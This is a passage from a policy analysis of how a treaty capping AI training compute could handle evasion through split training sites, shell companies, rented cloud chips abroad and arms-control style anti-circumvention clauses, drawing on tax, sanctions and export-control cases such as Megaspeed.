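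International law usually doesn't require proof of intent. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state breaks an obligation through conduct attributable to it, and intent matters only if the obligation requires it. Genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group, is the best-known example. When Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a pattern of conduct could prove such intent only if nothing else could explain it. The standard is high because the charge is so grave. If a treaty on AI training used the same standard, almost any plausible commercial explanation would defeat an accusation of splitting.

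Trade law has a more practical method. In 1999, the World Trade Organization's appeals body considered a Chilean tax on spirits that rose steeply with alcohol content. About three-quarters of Chile's own production fell into the lowest tax bracket, while about 95% of competing imports fell into the highest. The judges inferred the tax's protective purpose from its design and structure, without examining the intentions of individual legislators. A treaty body could likewise compare the sizes, locations and links of a state's clusters with what the state's stated reasons would require.

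The trade case depended on a court whose authority both sides had accepted, but the appeals body lost its ability to hear cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Tax law also has the advantage that a domestic court with power over both sides decides disputes between the tax authority and the private company it accuses. Under an AI treaty, the accuser may be a rival government, and no court can hear the case unless the accused state has consented.

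States can still use purpose tests inside their own legal systems. A treaty could oblige each government to make it a crime to split a training run in order to stay below the limit. National courts would then judge the intent of the engineers and executives involved. This would work against private evaders but would do little about a government that had ordered the split itself.

### Ordinary reasons for many sites

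AI companies have legitimate reasons to build in several places. One site may not have enough electricity, and land and power may be cheaper elsewhere. Placing servers near customers also lets companies answer requests faster. Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked data centres was a response to the shortage of power. A purpose test that treated every set of linked sites as suspicious would wrongly count normal engineering as evasion.

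Most of these reasons don't apply to very small sites, though. One of Nvidia's standard servers with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so an undeclared site with sixteen chips needs about 20 kilowatts. The seven such sites that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, after losses, would together need about 140 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply. A company could not believably claim that a power shortage forced it to spread 112 chips over seven buildings. It would also have paid for seven installations and accepted slower training, when one building would have been cheaper.

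The number of chips at each site is weaker evidence than the size of a bank deposit. Investigators found $9,500 deposits suspicious partly because few people have exactly that sum to deposit. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a laboratory that buys two ordinary servers has exactly sixteen chips, and many innocent owners would be exactly at the MIRI draft's limit. An inspector would have to find connections between sites, not just many sites of the same size.

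Volunteer networks are a harder case for a purpose test. The chips used to train Covenant-72B were in different places because they belonged to different participants. That would still be the reason if the network trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a clause with a purpose test would not apply to it, even though its model would be just as capable as one from a secret government programme with the same compute.

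### The case for a reasonable explanation test

Drafters could adapt the OECD's approach to avoid having to determine the operator's actual intent. Under an objective test, the treaty body would treat linked sites as an attempt to avoid the threshold if no other reasonable explanation fitted the facts. The operator would supply the explanation, because it knows why it chose the sites, and inspectors would check that explanation against records such as power contracts, construction dates and network traffic.

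One advantage of this test is that a state cannot escape it by producing a sincere official who knew nothing of the plan, and nobody has to expose a secret order to prove a case. The test also covers techniques the drafters did not foresee. If researchers found a new way to combine separately trained models that no counting rule covered, inspectors could still consider whether the operator had a reason to use it other than staying below the limit. An honest operator can answer by giving such a reason, which a strict numerical rule does not allow.

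The objection is that "reasonable" may come to mean whatever the accuser will accept. The IRS cases are a warning, because investigators needed no proof of another crime, benefited from the seizures and often left no sign that they had considered the owners' explanations. A rival government would have even stronger motives to disbelieve an explanation. It could make repeated accusations to slow a competitor or learn about its data centres. The accused state could refuse on security grounds to show power contracts or military network traffic, and the accuser could not tell from the refusal whether the state was hiding a violation.

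Several features of the tax rules would reduce this danger. Following *Eqiom*, the treaty could require the accusing state to present initial evidence of a link between the sites before the other state had to explain anything. An independent panel like the British one could give an opinion on whether the explanation was reasonable. The treaty could also include safe harbours, which are certain common arrangements that states agree not to challenge. A failure to explain could lead to an inspection, and the state would be found in violation only if inspectors then discovered a violation.

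The choice of standard depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. The British test favours the accused, which is tolerable in tax because a missed scheme costs money that the government can often replace. If inspectors under an AI treaty missed a forbidden training run, nobody could reliably reverse the result, since copies of the model might already have spread. This supports a lower standard of proof when inspectors want access to a site or a temporary halt to training. A halt also costs the operator money, so a deadline like the 30-day limit on IRS seizures would make sense if inspectors could finish their work in that time.

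### Intent or effect

An effect rule considers only what happened. If several sites trained one model and their total passed 10^24 FLOP, they broke the limit, whatever the reason. For a ban on large runs, this is the better choice, because the danger of a model does not depend on why its developer used ten buildings. Tax authorities accept a commercial reason as an answer because they want to tax business without preventing it. A treaty that bans a training run does want to prevent it, so cheap electricity should not excuse the result. (The Chemical Weapons Convention does rely on purpose, but it has to, because industry uses many of the same chemicals.)

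Purpose is more useful for the duty to declare sites. A strict rule that counted all of an owner's chips together would require a retailer with one AI server in each of its hundred shops to declare every shop. A rule against dividing a cluster to avoid a declaration would exempt the retailer and still cover the company that moved half its chips across the street. It would sometimes give the wrong result, but a mistake about a register is less serious than a mistake about a finished model. Purpose can also affect the penalty after an effect rule has established the violation, so that an operator who misunderstood the counting rules receives a lighter penalty than one who set out to evade them.

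The difficult case is a method that the counting rules do not cover. An effect rule would allow it until the parties amended the treaty, while a purpose test could forbid it at once but would give operators less warning of what was allowed. American law had a similar gap before 1986, when courts refused to punish structuring, and Congress could close it for later deposits with little harm done. The parties to an AI treaty could also close a gap for later training runs, but the first model trained by the new method would already exist.

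## Shell firms and rules on ownership and control

Seven companies could each buy sixteen H100s and put them in seven buildings. Their filings would list different names, directors and addresses, and none would hold enough chips to have to declare them. If one developer controlled all seven, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, even after the losses from training at separate sites.

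A rule that links sites through the model's parameters would cover this arrangement whoever owned the chips. But inspectors can apply such a rule only after finding the model or tracing the traffic between sites. Ownership is often easier to examine early on, because buying chips leaves invoices, customs entries and company filings. Knowing who owns the chips also helps identify who is responsible for the run.

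### Four ways to link companies

Lawyers use several tests to decide whether two companies are affiliated. The simplest is the percentage of one company's shares that the other owns. Voting control can differ from share ownership because some shares carry more votes than others. A founder with 10% of a company's shares has 53% of the votes if each of those shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one.

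Control in fact means the power to decide what a company does, whatever its shareholders' rights on paper. A lender or sole customer could dictate which model a company's chips train without owning any shares. Lastly, some rules add together the votes of people acting in concert, meaning people who cooperate under an agreement, written or not. Britain's Takeover Code requires anyone who reaches 30% of a listed company's votes to offer to buy the remaining shares, and it counts the votes of people acting in concert as one holding. It presumes that close relatives act together unless they show otherwise.

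### The 50% rules

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Its 50% rule extends the freeze to any company in which listed persons together own half or more, directly or through other companies. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, OFAC has historically applied the rule only to ownership on paper, not to control.

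The Commerce Department has a separate Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods such as AI chips. For years, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and continue buying until officials listed that one too. In September 2025, the department's export control bureau adopted the Treasury's approach in what it calls the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives this example:

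- Listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C needs a licence too.
- C owns 50% of company D, so D also needs one, although A and B's combined economic share in D is only 25%.

The rule therefore applies the 50% test again at each level. Exporters are liable even for honest mistakes. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question, obtain a licence or qualify for an exemption before shipping. A large minority stake or a shared director is only a "red flag" that calls for more checking, although officials can still list such a company by name.

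The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. A government that imposes an ownership rule alone can offer to suspend it in trade talks, whereas a treaty could require its members' consent to any suspension.

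### The 25% benchmark

Rules against money laundering require a company to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The usual threshold, which the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force also uses, is a 25% stake. If nobody holds that much, the company must look for someone who controls it by other means and, if there is no such person, name a senior manager. A laboratory with five owners holding 20% each could therefore list only its chief executive on the register.

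These rules also serve a different purpose from the 50% rules. The Treasury and the Commerce Department start from a list of known offenders and search for companies that belong to them. Enforcing an AI agreement would require identifying when the same person owns or controls several companies that nobody had accused of anything.

### One chain under each test

Suppose a founder owns all of an AI laboratory, the laboratory owns 60% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 55% of a firm with sixteen H100s. In a second version, the holding company owns only 49% of that firm, a former engineer of the laboratory owns 2%, and outside investors own the other 49%.

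| Test | Holding company owns 55% | Holding company owns 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% ownership, applied at each level | Linked | Not linked |
| 25% beneficial ownership, multiplied along the chain | Linked (33%) | Linked (29.4%) |
| Majority of votes | Linked | Not linked |
| Acting in concert | Linked | Linked if the engineer has agreed to vote with the holding company (51%) |
| Control in fact | Linked if the laboratory decides what the chips do | Linked if the laboratory decides what the chips do |

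Selling 6% of the chip firm avoids the 50% rule without changing who runs the firm. The engineer's 2% doesn't count toward the threshold, because the American rules add up only the stakes of listed owners. The 25% test still works, but if the holding company's stake fell to 40%, the founder's share would drop to 24% (0.6 × 0.4), below the threshold. A rule can prevent this by counting the whole 40%, since the laboratory controls the holding company. A 2024 EU regulation that applies from July 2027 takes roughly this approach.

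A nominee, who holds shares in their own name for someone else, is harder to deal with. If the founder's cousin held the entire stake in the chip firm and had privately agreed to follow the founder's instructions, the company's filings would show no connection to the laboratory. In law, the founder would still be the firm's beneficial owner and control it, but inspectors would have to prove the agreement existed.

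OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists signs that a transfer of ownership may be a sham, including a transfer to a relative, timing close to the date of the sanctions, a price that makes no commercial sense, a needlessly complex structure and a previous owner who stays involved. The guidance isn't legally binding and treats no single sign as decisive.

In June 2025, OFAC fined the investment firm GVA Capital about $216 million for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire under sanctions. GVA had dealt with him through his nephew. Jenner & Block report that GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not frozen, because sanctioned persons owned less than half of it. OFAC rejected that defence because GVA knew Kerimov still had an interest. But the conduct had ended in May 2021, and a penalty four years later could not stop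 a training run.

The law firm Davis Polk complains that the guidance erodes the clear line between ownership and control. Companies do need to know in advance whom they may deal with. An AI agreement could automatically treat firms as linked when ownership reaches a set percentage, and let inspectors prove control when it falls short. Below that percentage, it could penalize only people who knew of the control or had good reason to suspect it.

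### AI chips bought through intermediaries

Smugglers have already used companies in other countries to get AI chips past American export controls. In October 2025, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide the destination. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used trade records to identify 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. This is the group's reading of the records, not a court's finding, and the group thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

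According to Fortune (2025), Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and media reports connected the cases to transfers to China. Prosecutors used fraud charges because they needed an offence under domestic law, and Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Lying to a supplier can be an offence there, but the export itself may not be.

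The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) summarises facts from the company's own filings. Another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed, and the same two Singaporeans are the only listed officers of both. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

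The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with ties to state-backed investors. 7Road split off its Singapore business in 2023. The Times also found that a Malaysian subsidiary quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. At $500,000 for sixteen H100s, that sum would equip nearly 4,000 sites at the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s each.

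Who ultimately backs Megaspeed is in dispute. Nvidia reportedly said that the company has no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect it to past Chinese state investment. Both statements could be true, since a past investor may not be a current shareholder, and a shareholder list doesn't show who lent a company money.

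Senator Tom Cotton (2025) alleged that Megaspeed diverted chips to China through a network of shell companies and subsidiaries, but the accusation is still unproven. Megaspeed denies it and says that inspections by American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The American investigation began in 2024 and, like Singapore's, is continuing, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

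On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department based its decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and didn't say that any had occurred. A criminal court would require stronger proof, but officials still took about two years to meet this standard, nearly as long as the 740-day training run in Rahman's model.

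The seven entries name Megaspeed's Thai affiliate and its parent, Swiftdata, separately. If the Affiliates Rule had not been suspended, listing Megaspeed would automatically have covered any foreign company in which it owned at least half. Officials would still have had to name Swiftdata, because the rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parents. An AI agreement would have to link a company to its parents and subsidiaries, as well as to sister companies with the same parent.

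A minority stake may also have played a part. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* says that most of the Malaysian subsidiary's chips came from Aivres, an American server maker. A listed Chinese entity owns a third of Aivres through its parent. The figure comes from a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Aivres even when in force, because the stake is below 50% and the rule covers only foreign companies.

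Two weeks ago, the Commerce Department took a different approach in a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to customers with headquarters or an "ultimate parent" in China, so it needs no fixed ownership percentage. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, except for certain American-owned buyers. The licence requirement avoids tracing every buyer's owners, but it also burdens honest buyers in those countries.

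### What a treaty could add

Ownership chains often cross borders. The laboratory in the example could be in one country, the holding company in a second and the chips in a third. Each government would then see only part of the chain. A shared register of chip holders would let the treaty body put the parts together and find the same founder behind seven firms.

The register would have to include small holders, since the one in the MIRI draft would miss all seven. A short entry could be enough for small holders, giving the number of chips, the company's owners, anyone else who decides how it uses the chips, and the source of the money that bought them. The last two items matter most when a nominee holds the shares.

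A treaty also has to settle when a government is responsible for a private company's conduct. Under general international law, a state is responsible for what its ministries and armed forces do, but it is responsible for a private firm's conduct mainly when it instructs, directs or controls that conduct. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua. The court still held that the United States was not responsible for the rebels' abuses, because there was no proof that it had directed or enforced them. By that standard, investing in a chip company would not make a government responsible for the company's illegal training run.

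The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets a less demanding standard. It makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to training runs. But a government may have no way of knowing about sixteen chips in an office building, which are much easier to hide than a rocket launch.

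A duty of due diligence is less strict, requiring a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent violations by firms that it doesn't direct. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice explained that this means enforcing rules vigilantly as well as adopting them. A government would therefore break its duty if it banned large training runs but never inspected anyone, though not if it inspected seriously and missed a site.

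The two approaches can work together. A state could be automatically responsible for the chip holders it has registered, because it can supervise them. For hidden holders, it would owe a duty of diligence with specific tasks, such as making it a crime to hide a chip firm's true owner and investigating a foreign request within a fixed number of days. These tasks would stop each government from defining "reasonable efforts" as it prefers. They would also make the limits part of every member's domestic law, so a country like Singapore would no longer be enforcing someone else's rule.

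### Secrecy and unreliable registers

Companies would object that the register exposes their plans. A competitor could learn how many chips a laboratory had bought and who financed it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which firms worked for the military. Privacy law may also limit who can see the register. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened beneficial-ownership registers to the public, because it interfered too much with owners' private lives.

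These are good reasons to keep the register confidential, but weaker reasons not to have one. The IAEA already receives sensitive information about nuclear plants, and its agreements require it to protect commercial secrets. Still, a treaty body would employ people from rival countries, and a leak could do lasting damage. Governments might insist on keeping the full entries themselves and giving the treaty body only what it needs to match owners across borders. That would reduce the risk, but the treaty body would then rely on each government to record its own companies honestly.

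Many registers are also unreliable. Since 2016, Britain has required companies to name the people who control them, but it began to require proof of their identity only in November 2025. The United States exempted its domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns of opaque ownership structures and poor access to accurate data in some jurisdictions.

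A treaty could put the burden of proving ownership on the chip holder, much as the Affiliates Rule puts the burden of checking it on the exporter. A company that could not document its owners would have to declare all its chips, however few, and admit inspectors. This would be unfair to some honest firms in countries that keep poor ownership records. But the burden would be modest for a firm with sixteen chips in one room, and a company that hid its owners to avoid inspection would become subject to it.

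## Training on rented computers abroad

A developer can rent chips by the hour instead of owning them, using a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over the internet. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, this costs $1.4 million. The cheapest secret network in Rahman's model costs slightly more and takes two years. A developer renting 970 chips could finish in a month and would then have no hardware for inspectors to find.

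Most rented chips would be in large data centres that their owners had declared. Inspectors would know about these sites, but they would also need to know who was using them and whether the same customer was renting chips elsewhere.

### Who can see and stop a rented run

When a laboratory trains a model in its own building in its own country, one government can inspect the chips, question the staff and punish the company. Renting computers abroad divides these powers between governments.

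| Who | What they know or control | Rules that reach them |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What the model is, and the total compute across all providers | A ban on large runs, enforced through criminal law at home |
| The chip owner | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long | Customer identification and conditions on buying chips |
| The host state | The building, its power supply and inspectors' access | A register of sites and a duty to supervise local data centres |
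| The user's home state | The user's offices, staff and bank accounts | A duty to control its own companies wherever they train |

The state whose companies supply the chips can also attach conditions to their sale, which is how the United States has mostly tried to control rentals. But export law deals with goods that move, and renting a chip doesn't move it. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules.

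Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applied. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy these chips unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

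### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. If each server held the usual eight Nvidia chips, the company had rented about 2,400 chips.

The newspaper described a second case that November. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use them to train models for finance and scientific research. The seller was Aivres, the American server maker that also supplied Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The chips were equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and could perform around 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, 65 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

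Both rentals appear to have been lawful at the time. The buyer in the Indonesian case was not Chinese, and the rental itself was not an export. Megaspeed also sold computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, which would be different because sending them there requires a licence. The legal position of past rentals is now less settled, because the rule BIS issued in November 2026 makes assertions about earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster call these assertions contestable.

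### American attempts to control rentals

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110, which had called for these reports, provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre. A run split between two data centres would have fallen outside that definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule since.

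BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited how many chips each country could have. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes an exception for chips going to 18 allies and partners. Most other countries would have faced a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with separate allowances for approved data centre operators. A national cap also limits how much computing power foreigners can rent in that country, whoever they are.

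A further exception covered small orders. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, each recipient could get chips totaling up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year. That measure weights a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, as the MIRI draft does for sites. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the allowance came to about 1,700 H100s. Because the allowance applied to each recipient, officials would have had to check whether several recipients were really one company. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

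On the day it made that announcement, the bureau also published guidance about training AI models for Chinese customers. BIS (2025) warns that suppliers may need a licence if they know that a data centre will train a model for such a customer and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covers Americans who support the training. Suppliers may not deliberately avoid learning these facts, and BIS can put a foreign provider on the Entity List even if the provider has broken no rule. The guidance interprets general controls that still apply, but it did little to address INF Tech's stated aims. It would also be a poor template for a limit on compute, because a developer can train a general-purpose model for shopping and adapt it to intelligence work later.

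Congress has considered giving the department explicit power over remote use. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Two House members introduced a weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reports might help honest providers, but a provider that depends on one large customer has a good reason not to report that customer.

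The administration acted without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Since the rule took effect on 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide customers from China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s). The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later uses them this way.

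Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. Indosat's 2,300 chips have almost seven times the threshold's processing power, so Indosat would need a licence if INF Tech used them all. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. To rely on it, a provider has to know what its customers are computing as well as who they are.

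The threshold is high for a treaty like MIRI's, since 760 H100s can perform nearly 10^25 FLOP in a year. But Morrison Foerster explain that it applies across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should cover three buildings that one company runs as a single cloud. It is doubtful whether it covers three unrelated providers whose customer makes their machines exchange model updates every few hours, because the customer's software links the machines and the providers might not know about each other.

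### Reports from cloud providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed a broader role for companies that rent out computing power. They argued that these providers are natural intermediaries between governments and AI developers because they can keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off customers who break the rules. A provider can also estimate a customer's maximum possible compute use without access to the customer's code or data, because it already records the type of chip and the hours for billing.

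A customer who rents 250 H100s for 30 days uses 180,000 chip-hours. That allows up to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed, or about 2.6 × 10^23 at 40% of full speed. The provider can't tell from the bill alone which figure is right, or whether the customer trained a model or ran a finished one for the public. The provider's report would justify asking questions, but would not show that the customer had trained anything.

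The same customer could place identical orders with four providers and perform 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If providers had to report any customer who could have performed 10^24 FLOP at full speed, none of the four would file a report, and all would have complied with the rule. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP would catch these orders, but the customer could then divide the work among eight providers.

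Someone therefore has to add the reports together, which requires a much lower reporting threshold. The MIRI draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP would force a developer to use at least a hundred providers or false identities to avoid being reported. But 10^22 FLOP takes only about 7,000 chip-hours, or $14,000 of rent at the same price, and many universities and small companies would exceed that in an ordinary month. Reporting at this level would be tolerable if a billing system automatically sent a few lines, but much less so if every report led to an inspection or a delay.

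The records would also need a common identifier for each customer, since four providers might list the same laboratory under four names. If separate subsidiaries placed the orders, the ownership tests for shell firms would determine whether the orders should be combined. Resellers cause another gap because the data centre may know only the reseller, so the 2024 proposal was right to include them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that due diligence under the November rule also extends to a customer's owners, and quotes the rule's requirement to check "direct or indirect ownership or control".

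A database of these reports would raise the same secrecy concerns as a register of chip owners. But it would need to hold only names, chip-hours and dates, far less than the provider knows.

### Duties of the host and the home state

Suppose the laboratory is in country A and rents 250 H100s for 30 days in each of countries B, C, D and E. All five countries have joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

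Each host country could be responsible for what happens in data centres on its territory. The host can send inspectors into the building and order the provider to disconnect a customer, even when the government of A has secretly ordered the run. But B and the other three hosts each see only the 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP performed on their own territory. A host may also be reluctant to turn away customers who bring investment, particularly if a neighbouring country would accept them.

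**A duty on the home state.** A treaty could instead make Country A responsible for its laboratory's training anywhere in the world. A can demand the laboratory's contracts with all four providers and prosecute its executives. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member to apply its criminal law to prohibited acts that its nationals commit abroad, but this duty covers only natural persons. An AI treaty with the same wording might miss a foreign subsidiary with foreign staff, so it would also have to cover companies and the firms they control. Even then, A could not enter a data centre in B to check what its laboratory had told it.

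Tax authorities already impose both duties and share the records. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, banks identify foreign account holders and report their balances to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the account holder's home country. More than 100 jurisdictions take part. The home country can then compare reports from several foreign banks with the taxpayer's own return, which no single bank or host could do.

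For AI, each host would send its providers' records to the treaty body, which would add them up by customer. In the example, the total would pass 10^24 FLOP on the 29th day and half of that two weeks earlier. The body could then ask A for an explanation and ask the four hosts to suspend service if none came. Tax authorities have until nine months after the end of the year to exchange their data. On that schedule, the laboratory would have finished its model months before the records arrived, so providers would need to report running totals every few days, or the laboratory would have to declare the whole planned run before renting anything.

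This third answer is the best for a divided order, although it is also the most expensive and depends on governments sharing commercially sensitive records. The treaty should also divide responsibility between the states. It could count all the compute against the laboratory and its home state, and hold each host responsible only for identifying customers, sending records and acting on requests. Otherwise, B could blame A for failing to control its laboratory, and A could blame B for failing to inspect its data centre.

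### When the host has not joined

If country B stays outside the treaty, it has no duty to identify customers or admit inspectors. Country A is still bound by the treaty, so it could punish its laboratory for training there. It could also forbid its companies to rent computers in any country that doesn't share records. This ban would be simpler to enforce than a limit on compute, because a contract or payment to a provider in B would be enough to show a violation. But it would cut off legitimate customers from cheap computing power in places where nobody had broken any rule.

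Supplier states can demand customer checks in return for chips. The United States has already done this with China, which has not agreed to any limit on training. Under the conditions for some chip licences there, the recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Host countries that tolerate evasion also face pressure. Stan reports that the November rule mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as possible penalties.

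This works only while the host needs more chips from that supplier. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, ABC News reports, but refusing new sales doesn't affect the chips a company already has. A host could also turn to Chinese chips. A supplier state that acts alone may also put diplomacy first. President Trump, for example, suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A treaty could require every supplier state to impose such conditions.

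If the laboratory's home state is also outside the treaty, no member has authority over the laboratory or the building. Members could still deny both countries new chips and bar their own cloud providers from serving the laboratory. These measures may not stop a run of 10^24 FLOP, because 80 H100s that a host already owns can finish it in a year.

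## Arms control bans on circumvention

A country that has agreed to limit AI training can still help one that has not, by supplying chips, engineers or designs. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they negotiated limits on missiles, since either country could arm an ally that was not bound by any treaty. From 1972 onward, they put clauses against this into their agreements. Some clauses ban the transfer of particular weapons, while others ban circumvention in general or forbid new commitments that would conflict with the treaty.

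### What the clauses forbid

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. In Article IX (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side undertakes "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" the systems and components that the treaty limits. An agreed statement extended the transfer ban to blueprints and technical descriptions made specifically for building them. The clause is easy to apply because it names the objects and acts it prohibits. An American interceptor base in West Germany would have broken it, regardless of why the United States built it.

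SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, capped long-range missiles and bombers. In Article XII, each side promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The last phrase makes the ban broad enough to cover methods that involve no other country, including ones nobody had thought of in 1979. But the treaty never defines circumvention, so each side had to decide for itself what the word meant.

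More specific rules dealt with evasions that the drafters could foresee. If either side had developed and tested one launcher for intercontinental missiles, all launchers of that type counted. The Soviet Union agreed to give the 31 bombers it used as refuelling tankers visible features showing that they could not serve as bombers, because its word alone was not enough. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut these arsenals, applied the same principle to warheads. According to the text from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), each existing type of missile counted as carrying a number of warheads fixed in a shared database, so neither side could gain by claiming that a particular missile carried fewer.

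The MIRI draft's limit on sites works the same way, so a general clause needs to cover only the methods that the counting rules miss.

Article XIII of SALT II forbids each side to take on international obligations that conflict with the treaty. Even without this article, a promise to another state would not excuse a violation, but the article makes the promise itself a violation. Suppose a member of an AI treaty signs an agreement with a non-member to jointly train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the treaty's limit. With a similar article, the member would break the treaty by signing, rather than when the run passed the limit, so other members could object before that happened.

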